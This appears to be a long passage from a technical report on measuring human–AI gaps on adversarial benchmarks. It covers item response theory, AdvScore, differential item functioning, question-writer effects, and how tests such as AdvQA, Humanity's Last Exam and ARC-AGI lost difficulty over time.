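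One remedy is to add a term for each pair of answerer and item. Luo and colleagues place answerers and items on a map and subtract the distance between them:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ + (item's easiness) − (distance from answerer to item)

The log-odds is the input to the logistic function. An item could then lie close to most people and far from most models, which would make it adversarial in a way that a and b can't represent. Luo and colleagues applied the method only to AI models, so it is still unknown whether people and models would separate on such a map.

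### Where the writer's contribution goes

The two-parameter formula has terms for the answerer's ability and the item's difficulty and discrimination, but none for the person who wrote the item. If a writer is unusually good at fooling models, the effect has to appear in the estimates of those three terms or as poor fit.

When only one writer has this skill, much of its effect appears as higher discrimination (a). Suppose people have an ability of 1 and models an ability of 0. On an ordinary writer's item, 73% of people and 50% of models answer correctly, which gives a = 1. On a skilled writer's item, 73% of people but only 10% of models answer correctly, which gives a = 3.2. The second item may have a higher a only because it exploits something that models do badly, not because it measures ability in general better.

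When all the writers have this skill, it appears as low ability in the models. In an earlier example, two teams wrote items against the same model, and people got 90% right on both sets while the model got 40% on one and 75% on the other. If every item in a set has a = 1 and the same difficulty, the inverse logistic function converts these percentages into differences in ability. The model is 2.6 units below people on the first team's set and 1.1 units below on the second team's. Separate IRT fits to the two sets would therefore give a difference more than twice as large on the first set, even though the model and the people are the same.

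Selecting items by their outcomes distorts the ability estimates in the same way. If the person and the model each answer 90% of a field's questions correctly, and we keep only the items that the model failed, the model's original answers give it a score of zero. According to *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, a true score of zero corresponds to an ability of minus infinity under the two-parameter formula. A program that assumes most abilities are near zero would give a large negative estimate instead.

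A retest makes the estimate finite but doesn't remove the bias. When the model's failures were a mix of slips and stable weaknesses, it scored 45% on the retest, and the person still scored 90%. If the items are equally difficult and a = 1, that puts the person 2.4 units above a model that is equally good at the field. Adding more answerers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it, because the bias comes from the choice of items.

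A related problem occurs in computerised adaptive tests, where a program chooses each person's next item based on their earlier answers. *Addressing Selection Bias in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2023) simulated such tests using two real sets of exam answers and found that fitting IRT to the selected answers scrambled the ranking of items by difficulty. Adversarial selection applies to the whole test rather than to each person, but in both cases the data are not a fair sample of answerer-item pairs.

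AdvQA is a milder case than the worked example because Sung and colleagues later scored only one of the four systems that its writers worked against, a search system called DPR. For GPT-4 and the other systems they scored, the selection effect depends on how well the questions transferred.

### A prize and a measure in one

Sung and colleagues told AdvQA's writers in advance that AdvScore would decide the prizes, while the writers of the other three sets had different goals. AdvQA's lead in the table therefore shows that writers who aim for a large gap and sharp questions can produce them. It is weaker evidence that AdvQA is better for comparing people with models.

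The prize also had an odd incentive if the organisers fitted all the writers' questions together, because the formula could give one writer some of the credit for what another found. Suppose Ana writes questions that people answer and models miss. Her questions raise the estimated ability of people and lower that of models, which increases the margin on many of Ben's questions, even if his are equally hard for people and models.

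The estimates behind the scores are based on few answers. Livingston says that most experts would want at least 250 responses per item for the two-parameter model, and that many would want more. Sung and colleagues collected 1,839 human responses to AdvQA's 182 questions, or about ten per question, along with answers from ten models. The assumed distributions of ability, difficulty and discrimination prevent absurd estimates, but with so little data they also strongly influence the results. The average score for a whole set of questions is more reliable than the score of any one question.

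### What the measure does well

AdvScore still improves on counting how often a model fails. Sung and colleagues point out that earlier measures, such as the share of attacks that succeed, ignored whether people could answer the question. Under AdvScore, a nearly impossible question with b = 6 and a = 1 gets almost no credit, because its margin is below 0.01 for groups with abilities of 1 and 0.

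IRT also allows for different people answering different questions. Each AdvQA tournament began with only 30 questions, and some teams were stronger than others. If one question went to the best teams and another to the worst, raw accuracy would make the first look easier. An IRT fit can correct for this as long as some answerers take questions from more than one tournament. AI models are well suited to this because they can be given every question.

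The sign of a set's average margin is also useful as a description of that set. A negative value for Bamboogle means that skilled models now do better on it than the crowdworkers tested, so the set no longer serves its original purpose. That conclusion doesn't require any single item to be adversarial, or the ability scale to hold outside the test. To find which questions exploit a weakness of models, researchers need a formula in which an item can be harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Sung and colleagues encourage others to apply more advanced IRT models, citing the one with five kinds of ability as an example.

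## Measuring questions that favour one group, and the writer's share in them

The Rasch model is the simplest version of item response theory. It gives every item the same discrimination, so only ability and difficulty remain:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a person has ability θ₁ and a model has ability θ₂, their log-odds on an item of difficulty b are θ₁ − b and θ₂ − b. The difference is θ₁ − θ₂, which doesn't depend on b and is therefore the same on every item.

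| Difficulty b | Person (θ = 2) | Model (θ = 0) | Gap in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95% | 73% | 22 | 2 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 | 2 |
| 4 | 12% | 2% | 10 | 2 |

The gap between the person and the model in percentage points changes with difficulty, but the difference in log-odds doesn't. If the two had equal ability, the percentage-point gap would also be zero on every item. So a writer who only made items harder could not bias the comparison.

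Statisticians in the Rasch tradition treat this property as a requirement. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that when data fit the formula badly, these statisticians look for a fault in the items or the people using them, rather than adding terms to make the formula fit. An adversarial test should fit badly, because its writers look for items that are harder for an AI model than for an equally able person.

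### Testing an item for DIF

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able members of two groups differ in their chance of answering it correctly. In the formula, an item with DIF against models has an extra term d that applies only to them, so their log-odds of a correct answer are θ − b − d. If d = 2, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when an equally able person has an 88% chance.

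A gap in raw scores doesn't establish DIF, because one group may be more able. Researchers therefore match people and models by their scores on the rest of the test. Suppose 100 people and 100 models take a test of 21 items. To check one item, researchers sort all 200 by their scores on the other 20.

| Score on the other 20 items | People who got the item right | Models that got it right |
|---|---|---|
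| 0–6 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 7–13 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| 14–20 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Everyone | 59 of 100 (59%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

Models do better on the item overall only because more of them have high scores on the rest of the test. Within every score band, people do better. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into a single odds ratio, here about 2.4 in favour of people. Under a common guideline, a ratio of 2 or more counts as large DIF.

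Logistic regression is an alternative that needs no bands. It predicts whether an answer is correct from the answerer's score on the other items, the answerer's group (people or models), and the product of score and group. The product term can capture an item that favours people among weak answerers and models among strong ones.

### Why the test needs anchor items

Both methods assume that the other 20 items are fair. If writers have made all 21 items harder for models by the same amount, an able model will get a low score on the other 20. Researchers will then match it with weaker people, who do just as badly on the 21st, so no item will show DIF. The same problem appears in the algebra, since θ − b − d equals (θ − d) − b, the formula for a less able model on a fair item.

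If writers made only half of the items 2 units harder for models, the matching would be off by about 1 unit. The adversarial half would then seem to disadvantage models by about 1 unit, and the ordinary half would seem to favour them by about the same amount.

To avoid this, researchers match the groups on anchor items, which they have reason to think favour neither side. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave translations of the same questions to about 100 language models. As anchors, they chose the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They used these to line up the English scale with that of each other language, then tested the remaining items for shifts in difficulty. The shifts came from particular items, not from whole languages. Among 250 mathematics problems, the ranking of the steadiest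 typically varied by about three places between languages, and that of the least steady by about 92.

Choosing the steadiest items as anchors works if most items are fair. In an adversarial test, most items may be harder for models by a similar amount, so they would look steady relative to each other. The procedure could then pick them as anchors and miss the bias. The anchors should therefore come from items that nobody wrote or selected to be hard for a model.

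Even ordinary items may favour one side, as quiz questions do when they open with clues that suit a search program. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of mathematics problems from the answers of 35 models, and these estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings of difficulty. Some of the disagreement may come from the ratings, because a problem's rated difficulty can differ from how often people solve it. Still, researchers can't assume that a problem is a good anchor just because its writer never saw a model's answers. A finding of DIF against models always means that an item is harder for them relative to the chosen anchors.

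### Students and chatbots on the same exams

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied these methods to two exams written for people. One was a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students, and the other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each took both exams 20 times.

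To find out how often the methods wrongly flag items, the researchers reran the analysis 50 times for each exam, with random samples of people in place of the chatbots. Any item flagged in these runs was a mistake, since both groups were human. The Mantel–Haenszel method flagged many items. Logistic regression flagged none on the entrance exam and only a few on the chemistry test, where the items flagged most often barely separated strong students from weak ones. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend using logistic regression after removing such items.

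Logistic regression flagged ten items on each exam. On the chemistry test, four favoured chatbots and six favoured students. On the entrance exam, six favoured chatbots and four favoured people. Two experts in chemistry teaching then looked for explanations of the chemistry results, four of which appear below.

| Subject of the chemistry item | Students | Chatbots | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether mass changes in an experiment with a metal | 48.4% | 97.9% | Chatbots |
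| What table salt consists of | 56.3% | 86.5% | Chatbots |
| A diagram of particles in a solution | 91.8% | 47.9% | Students |
| Gas volumes measured "under the same conditions" | 78.3% | 36.5% | Students |

In several items that favoured chatbots, the writers had included wrong options based on common student misconceptions, such as the idea that salt is made of atoms instead of ions. These options were meant to catch students, and the chatbots avoided them. Items that favoured students depended on a diagram, a subtle phrase or a long calculation. The gas question, for example, required realising that under equal conditions, volumes are proportional to amounts of gas.

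These explanations are tentative, because the experts knew which side each item favoured before they began and did not look at unflagged items, which might have had the same features. The method also partly produced the near balance between items favouring each side. Zeinfeld and colleagues had no separate anchors and matched on all the other items, so an advantage that ran through the whole exam would have looked like higher ability.

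The 120 sets of chatbot answers also came from only six chatbots. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking the same model again can reduce noise but doesn't add an independent respondent. If one chatbot always misreads a diagram, counting its 20 attempts as 20 independent failures makes the evidence for DIF look stronger than it is. The runs with human samples couldn't reveal this problem because those samples contained different people.

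### When DIF comes from a second skill

An item can show differential item functioning (DIF) because it measures a skill that the matching score mostly leaves out. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 items from American school tests in English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics the tests covered on purpose. For instance, a geometry question might favour one group of students because they know more geometry, and that would be no reason to delete it.

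Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found something similar between AI models. They compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic on HarmBench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. On a handful of requests, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall tendency to refuse behaved differently. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models separately on direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, so the overall score had probably mixed several tendencies. They add that real differences between developers could remain within each kind of request.

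Multidimensional IRT deals with this by giving each answerer several abilities. The quiz study by Gor and colleagues introduced a version called CAIMIRA, which describes an answerer by five skills, s₁ to s₅. Each item has a difficulty d on every skill and a relevance r, which is the weight that the skill receives:

P(correct) = σ(r₁(s₁ − d₁) + r₂(s₂ − d₂) + … + r₅(s₅ − d₅))

The five relevances are positive and add up to 1. A person might have a skill of 1.5 at indirect clues and 0 at history, and a model the reverse. On an item with zero difficulty and relevances of 0.9 for indirect clues and 0.1 for history, the person's total is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which gives a 79% chance of answering correctly. The model's total is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, which gives a 54% chance. On an item with the two relevances swapped, the person's chance is 54% and the model's is 79%. A Rasch analysis of a balanced test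 would estimate the same ability for the person and the model, and both items would show DIF.

CAIMIRA fits over 300,000 responses from the quiz players and AI systems to 3,042 items. Each item is a Quizbowl question cut off partway through its clues, so the same question appears once with its first clue, once with its first two, and so on. Gor and colleagues examined which questions drew on each of the five skills, then named the skills.

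| Skill | Typical questions | Who did well |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive recall | Stories and characters described without names | People |
| History and events | Links between people, places and events | Large language models |
| Scientific facts | Concepts from the sciences | People and large language models |
| Cultural records | Who wrote, painted or led what | Most answerers, as the questions were fairly easy |
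| Complex semantics | Popular events described in intricate sentences | Search systems |

The strongest systems, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, date from 2024 or earlier, so the last column does not show how current systems perform. The scoring also differed between groups. Gor and colleagues assumed that a player who answered correctly after two clues would also be correct after three, while a model had to answer each version of the question and could be misled by the third clue. Search systems got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in the documents they found. The questions had been public since 2011, so some models may have been trained on them.

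By modelling several skills, researchers can tell when a writer has shifted a test towards something people do well. They are less likely to detect a narrow trick, because a skill shows up in the model only if it affects many items. CAIMIRA also calculates an item's relevance and difficulty from its text. Translating one title in the Brahms question into German defeated the machine, for example, but CAIMIRA would probably give both versions nearly the same relevance and difficulty because their wording is so similar.

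### Curves at each level of difficulty

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, propose replacing a model's average score on an adversarial test with a curve of its accuracy at each level of difficulty. The average depends on how many items the test has at each level. A model that gets 95% of easy items and 50% of hard ones right scores 86% on a test with 80% easy items, but 72.5% on a test with 50% easy items. Its curve is the same for both tests, and anyone who knows a test's mix of easy and hard items can calculate the average from the curve.

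Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tried this on three collections of images, measuring an image's difficulty by how often a range of earlier systems had misclassified it. They made adversarial versions by adding extra hard images from the same source. One network scored 69% on an adversarial version of CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. They predicted from the network's curve that it would score 76.4% on ordinary photographs, and it scored 76.7%.

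The prediction works only if the items at each difficulty level are still a fair sample of items that hard. In one version of a clothing image collection, the researchers had also evened out the number of images per category, which changed the sample slightly. The prediction for a simple network was 78.8%, but its true score was 75.0%. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues warn that specially constructed items can fail to be a fair sample at all.

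They tested no people, but researchers could plot a model's accuracy against each item's difficulty for people, measured by the share of people who miss it. This would correct for a test that contains more questions that everybody finds hard, but not for differential item functioning (DIF). If test builders keep only the items that a model failed, that model's recorded score is zero at every level of difficulty, even on items that 99% of people answer correctly.

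### Adding the writer to the formula

None of these methods has a term for who wrote an item. Examiners have a similar problem with essays, because some markers are stricter than others. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual solution, the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. The model subtracts each marker's severity from the log-odds, as the ordinary Rasch model subtracts an item's difficulty.

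A single measure of severity may not be enough, because a marker can be strict about spelling and lenient about argument. Sachdeva and Boudol studied nine language models that rated online comments on ten questions about hate speech. They fixed the scale using ratings from thousands of people, then estimated each model's severity. All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. The researchers then added an interaction term for each pair of model and question to show where a model departed from its general severity. Of the 90 terms, 30 were statistically significant, far more than chance would produce. For example, most models were stricter than expected about whether a comment called for violence or genocide, and readier than expected to call it hate speech.

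The same formula can describe question writers, with the writer in the marker's place:

log-odds = ability − item difficulty − writer effect − writer–group interaction

The writer effect, w, is how hard the writer's items are for everyone. The writer–group interaction, g, is how much harder they are for models than for people of equal ability, so it is zero when the answerer is a person. A person's log-odds are θ₁ − b − w and a model's are θ₂ − b − w − g. Subtracting one from the other gives

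difference = θ₁ − θ₂ + g

A writer's general severity affects people and the model equally, so it cancels out when the two are compared. The comparison is confounded only by the interaction between writer and group, which is how much harder a writer makes questions for one group than for the other. The table shows four writers whose items all have b = 0, when people and the model both have an ability of 2.

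| Writer | Writer effect w | Interaction g | People | Model | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 73% | 50% | 1 |

The model fails half of the items by each of B, C and D, but B's items are hard for everybody. Counting only the model's failures would wrongly rate the three writers as equally good at exploiting its weaknesses.

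The writer effect cancels when researchers compare people and models in log-odds, but not necessarily in percentages. If the two groups differ in ability, a severe writer can widen or narrow the percentage gap without any interaction between writer and group. Differences in how sharply items discriminate can also be mistaken for an interaction. If one writer's items discriminate twice as sharply as others, the same difference in ability will produce twice the difference in log-odds. Researchers can check for this using people's answers alone, because sharper items should also separate strong people from weak ones more clearly.

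### Estimating the interaction

In the earlier example of two teams that wrote questions against the same model, the differences in log-odds were 2.6 and 1.1, so the first team's interaction is 1.5 units larger than the second's. The scores don't determine how large either interaction is. The model might be as able as people, with interactions of 2.6 and 1.1, or 1.1 units less able, with interactions of 1.5 and zero.

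To separate these possibilities, each writer also needs to write ordinary items without seeing a model's answers or trying to beat the model. Suppose two writers, Lena and Omar, each write both kinds of item, and the items within each set are equally hard.

| Writer | Kind of item | People | Model | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | Ordinary | 85% | 85% | 0.0 |
| Lena | Adversarial | 80% | 40% | 1.8 |
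| Omar | Ordinary | 90% | 75% | 1.1 |
| Omar | Adversarial | 60% | 35% | 1.0 |

When Lena tries to defeat the model, the difference in log-odds between people and the model rises by 1.8. When Omar tries, it hardly changes, because his items become harder for people too. Yet the model scores lowest on Omar's adversarial items, and his percentage gap grows from 15 to 25 points, so someone looking only at the raw figures could conclude that he has found a special weakness. The ordinary items serve as anchors. If they already favour one side, the change of 1.8 still measures what Lena's adversarial writing added, but it doesn't show whether her ordinary items were fair.

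The writers should produce their ordinary items before they practise on the model. Otherwise, habits they learned from its mistakes could make the ordinary items partly adversarial. The same people and models should answer every writer's items, because a difference between two writers could otherwise come from who answered their items. The answerers should include models that the writers never saw, and researchers should estimate the interaction for the target model separately.

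Builders must also not select items using the answers they later score, because the estimate would then combine the writer's skill with the selection effect, and a retest would not separate them. It is better to keep every valid item, whether or not it fooled the model, and to have checkers judge validity without seeing the model's answers. The checkers should not be people whose scores enter the comparison.

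Earlier experiments used parts of this design. In LivingArena, ten models questioned one another, so any two questioners faced mostly the same opponents, but the contest included no people and no ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues collected ordinary and adversarial questions about the same passages, but from different crowdworkers.

A full study would need many items from each writer, since DIF varies from item to item. If its standard deviation among a writer's items is 1 log-odds unit, then 25 ordinary and 25 adversarial items give the writer's change in log-odds a standard error of at least √(1/25 + 1/25), or about 0.28. That many items is enough to distinguish Lena from Omar, but not to rank two writers who differ by 0.3. With 100 items of each kind, the minimum standard error falls to about 0.14.

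The study would also need more than a few writers, to estimate how much the interaction varies between them as well as its average. If ten writers all had interactions near 1.8, replacing one with another would hardly change the human–model gap, and the models would have weaknesses that any of these writers could find. If the interactions ranged from 0 to 3.6, the average could still be 1.8, but the gap on a test written by one of the ten would depend heavily on which one the builders had hired.

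## How adversarial questions lose their difficulty as models change

Even a careful measurement of the gap between people and models applies only to the models available at the time. On SimpleBench, the best models went from half the human score to slightly above it in about two years. Such a rise can have at least four causes, so it may not reflect growing ability. Each cause calls for a different comparison.

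| Cause of a higher score | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Chance failures that do not repeat | The old model's original answers and its new answers to the same questions |
| Better general ability | Old and new models on questions that no developer could have trained on |
| Training on the published questions or their type | Published questions, secret ones of the same type, and questions of a new type |
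| New tools or a new test setup | One model on the same questions under both setups |

Suppose writers produce 1,000 questions that a model fails, publish half and keep the rest secret. Two years later, researchers retest the old model and then try a new one.

| Answerer | Published half | Secret half |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, original answers | 0% | 0% |
| Old model, asked again | 10% | 10% |
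| New model | 55% | 40% |
| New model with web search | 75% | 50% |

The score on the published half has risen by 75 points. The old model gains ten of them by answering again, because some of its failures were slips. On the secret half, which it can't have seen, the new model scores 30 points higher than the old model's second attempt. It scores another 15 points higher on the published half, probably because it was trained on those questions. Web search adds 20 points on the published half but only 10 on the secret half, so about half of its benefit on the published half may come from finding the answers online.

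The 30 points may not all reflect greater ability either. If the developers trained the new model on thousands of similar questions, it would do better on the secret half too, and researchers could detect this only with a new type of question. The new model may also make different mistakes from the old one without making fewer. To check for this, researchers could test another old model that the writers never worked against.

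### Adversarial trivia from 2020 to 2024

Sung and colleagues designed AdvScore partly to detect when a test has stopped being adversarial. They tracked four sets of questions from 2020 to 2024, starting with only the search system DPR for 2020. They added GPT-3 for 2021, GPT-3.5 Turbo for 2022, GPT-4 and three others for 2023, and the Llama 3 models for 2024.

| Set | Year written | Trend in AdvScore | Latest AdvScore |
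|---|---|---|---|
| TrickMe | 2018 | Highest of the four in 2020, then a sharp fall | 0.13 |
| Fool Me Twice | 2021 | Negative since 2022 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | 2022 | Negative since 2022 | −0.21 |
| AdvQA | 2023 | Smallest fall | 0.31 |

AdvQA's result is surprising because its writers practised on DistilBERT and T5, which were much weaker than GPT-4. If they had mainly found quirks of those two models, GPT-4 should have answered most of the questions easily. The small fall in difficulty suggests that other models shared many of the weaknesses the writers found.

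The sets also differ in age. By 2024, the TrickMe questions were about six years old and AdvQA's only about one, so developers had far more time to train on TrickMe, deliberately or not. AdvQA did not exist in 2020, so its scores for the early years come from giving new questions to old models. Sung and colleagues acknowledge they can't pinpoint the causes. They suggest that models may have become better at checking facts or may have seen questions like those in Fool Me Twice during training, and that Bamboogle became easier because its questions all use the same simple two-step trick.

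AdvQA's writers tried to defeat DPR, among other systems, so DPR should do especially badly on AdvQA. That would bias the comparison in the other direction, by raising the set's 2020 score and exaggerating the later fall, but AdvQA's score still fell the least.

Sung and colleagues also looked for what kept AdvQA difficult, and found that commonsense knowledge and everyday topics had the strongest links to difficulty. But only 8 of the 182 questions relied on common sense and only 11 were about everyday life, so this is weak evidence about what models still lacked.

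### Does re-estimating the scale affect the trend?

Adding a model changes the data used to calculate AdvScore, so the score of an unchanged question can move for technical reasons. Shifting the zero point of the ability scale does not affect the predictions, which depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty.

Changing the unit of the ability scale does affect AdvScore. The fit assumes that abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. If new models double the true spread, the program can halve all the abilities and difficulties and double each item's discrimination without changing the predictions. But AdvScore includes a bonus for discrimination. If an item's discrimination goes from 1 to 2, the bonus multiplies the score by 1.86 instead of 1.63, so AdvScore rises by 14% although nobody has become more or less likely to answer correctly.

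The choice of "skilled" models can have a larger effect, because AdvScore counts a model as skilled if its ability is above the average of the models tested. Suppose three models have abilities of 0, 1 and 2. Their average is 1, so only the best one counts as skilled. If skilled people also have an ability of 2, the margin between them and skilled models is zero on every question. If researchers then add a weak model with an ability of −3, the average falls to 0, the models at 1 and 2 both count as skilled, and their mean ability is 1.5. On a question with a difficulty and discrimination of 1, people now have a 73% chance of success and skilled models 62%, so adding the weak model has made the question adversarial.

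This could easily have happened between 2020 and 2024, since the later models included small ones such as Llama 2 7B as well as GPT-4. The rule also doesn't work for 2020, which had only one model, because a single model can't be above its own average. The calculation for that year must have used some exception.

The balance between human and model answers also changed. AdvQA has about ten human answers per question, so when only one model is included, a question's estimated difficulty mostly reflects how hard people find it. When ten models are included, about half of the evidence comes from them.

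Re-estimation alone is unlikely to have caused TrickMe's sharp fall or turned two sets negative, because the 2024 models were much better than a 2020 search system. But it could affect smaller differences, including how much less AdvQA fell than the others. A safer method would estimate the questions once, hold those estimates fixed, and plot each year's best model separately. Researchers could also publish every model's accuracy on each set beside human accuracy.

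### Humanity's Last Exam

The best score on Humanity's Last Exam has risen from about 8% to 74.2% in less than two years. The first two scores in the table come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the two for Claude Mythos Preview from a copy of Anthropic's evaluation notes titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the last from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

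| Model | Date | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Early 2025 | No | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | No | 25.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | No | 56.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Yes | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Yes | 74.2% |

Chance failures can explain little of this. o1 was one of the models that the exam's makers used to filter questions, and its 8.0% comes from a fresh run, so the score includes any gain from questions it had first missed by bad luck. Being absent from the filter also gave a model little advantage, since DeepSeek R1, which the makers had not used, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions.

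Tools account for a modest part of Mythos Preview's lead over o1. Searching the web and running code added about eight points to its score, and without them it was still 49 points ahead. According to the notes, Anthropic also tried to prevent the model from looking up the exam's answers. It blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if it seemed to come from such a source.

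Those precautions don't prevent a developer from training on the questions, which have been public since early 2025. The exam's makers therefore list models released after that date separately, and they keep a private set of questions to detect such training. If a model does much better on the public set than on equally hard private questions, its developer probably trained it on the public ones.

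Mistakes in the answer key offer another check, because a model that repeats a wrong official answer has probably seen the key. In the makers' audit, experts disputed about 15% of the official answers. If those answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85% on that version of the exam. A score well above that would be suspicious, but the best score is still below 85%.

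Better ability probably explains most of the rise. Anthropic reports that its 5.2 models solved two open problems in black hole physics, which had no existing answers to train on. This shows that the models can do advanced physics, but not how many of the 66 points come from ability.

A company's safety rules can also change a model's score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in independent testing while refusing to answer 9% of the questions. If every refusal counted as wrong, the model correctly answered about 58% of the questions it attempted. A later version that refused fewer questions would score higher even if it were no more accurate on the ones it attempted.

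### Tests that nobody wrote against one model

The ARC-AGI puzzles lost their difficulty at least as quickly, although their designers aimed them at machines in general rather than at one model's answers. The first version remained difficult the longest. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in May 2025 but only 3.0% on its successor. The paper treats scores under 5% as mostly noise.

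The table shows the later results. Unlike the commercial models, the contest entries ran without internet access and on limited hardware.

| Test | Date | System and setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3, medium reasoning effort | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models at launch | Below 1% |
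| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, adapted setup | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted setup | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 72.56% |

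The 2026 contest results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and the Claude score comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, not just on the share of games finished.

The test setup can greatly affect a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that they still fit. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with the standard setup and 98.4% with the adapted one. The model, the games and the effort were the same, so the setup must have caused nearly all of the 60-point difference. The adapted setup also cost less, because the model needed less work to finish.

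Earlier models could also do more than their scores suggested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes making the same two changes for GPT-5.6. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 finished all six levels with the new one. People remember what they have tried in a game, so a setup that discards a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage to them. The very low scores of March 2026 may therefore have partly measured poor memory rather than poor reasoning.

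Contest teams built their own forms of memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files as they play. The system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard using a compressed open model on a single graphics card, with no training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

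Training on similar puzzles probably helped models with the earlier versions of ARC-AGI. The puzzles are coloured grids that programs store as numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that was given these numbers without being told the name of the test or which colour each number stood for. The model still used the right colours in its reasoning, so it had almost certainly seen a lot of ARC material in training. This doesn't prove that it had memorised any answers, and the official test puzzles were not public.

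The ARC history also shows that a test can lose nearly all its difficulty within months even if nobody wrote it to defeat a particular model. So when an adversarial test becomes easy that quickly, its writers' specialised skill may not be the reason.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. Its builders first collected embarrassing mistakes that people had shared on social media, and wrote a trial set of 500 prompts from these and other sources. From these prompts they derived 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects and following simple rules, and then wrote new seed questions that each tested one skill.

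The filter used five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model answered every candidate question four times, and a question qualified if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. 321 seed questions passed this filter and also met the requirement that people find them easy and a model's failure surprising.

Requiring at least one wrong answer in 20 is a very weak filter. If each model answers a question correctly 98% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, so about a third of such questions would pass.

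| Each model's chance of a correct answer | Chance that the question passes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 88% |
| 98% | 33% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

One weak model can be enough for most questions to pass. If Flash-Lite answered correctly 80% of the time and the other four models 99% of the time, a question would have a 65% chance of passing, mostly because of Flash-Lite. A seed question may therefore reflect a lasting weakness of the best model, a weakness of the smallest one, or a single unlucky answer.

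The finished exam contains 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the skills. Each family consists of a seed and three variants with different wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them in several ways.

| What the model has to do | Five best models |
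|---|---|
| Answer a prompt correctly in a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Succeed on a family when given four tries | 100% |
| Answer a whole family correctly in every try | 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

The strictest score counts a family only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers. A model that got each answer right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would succeed on about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The five best models averaged 85.8%, so their errors must cluster in certain families.

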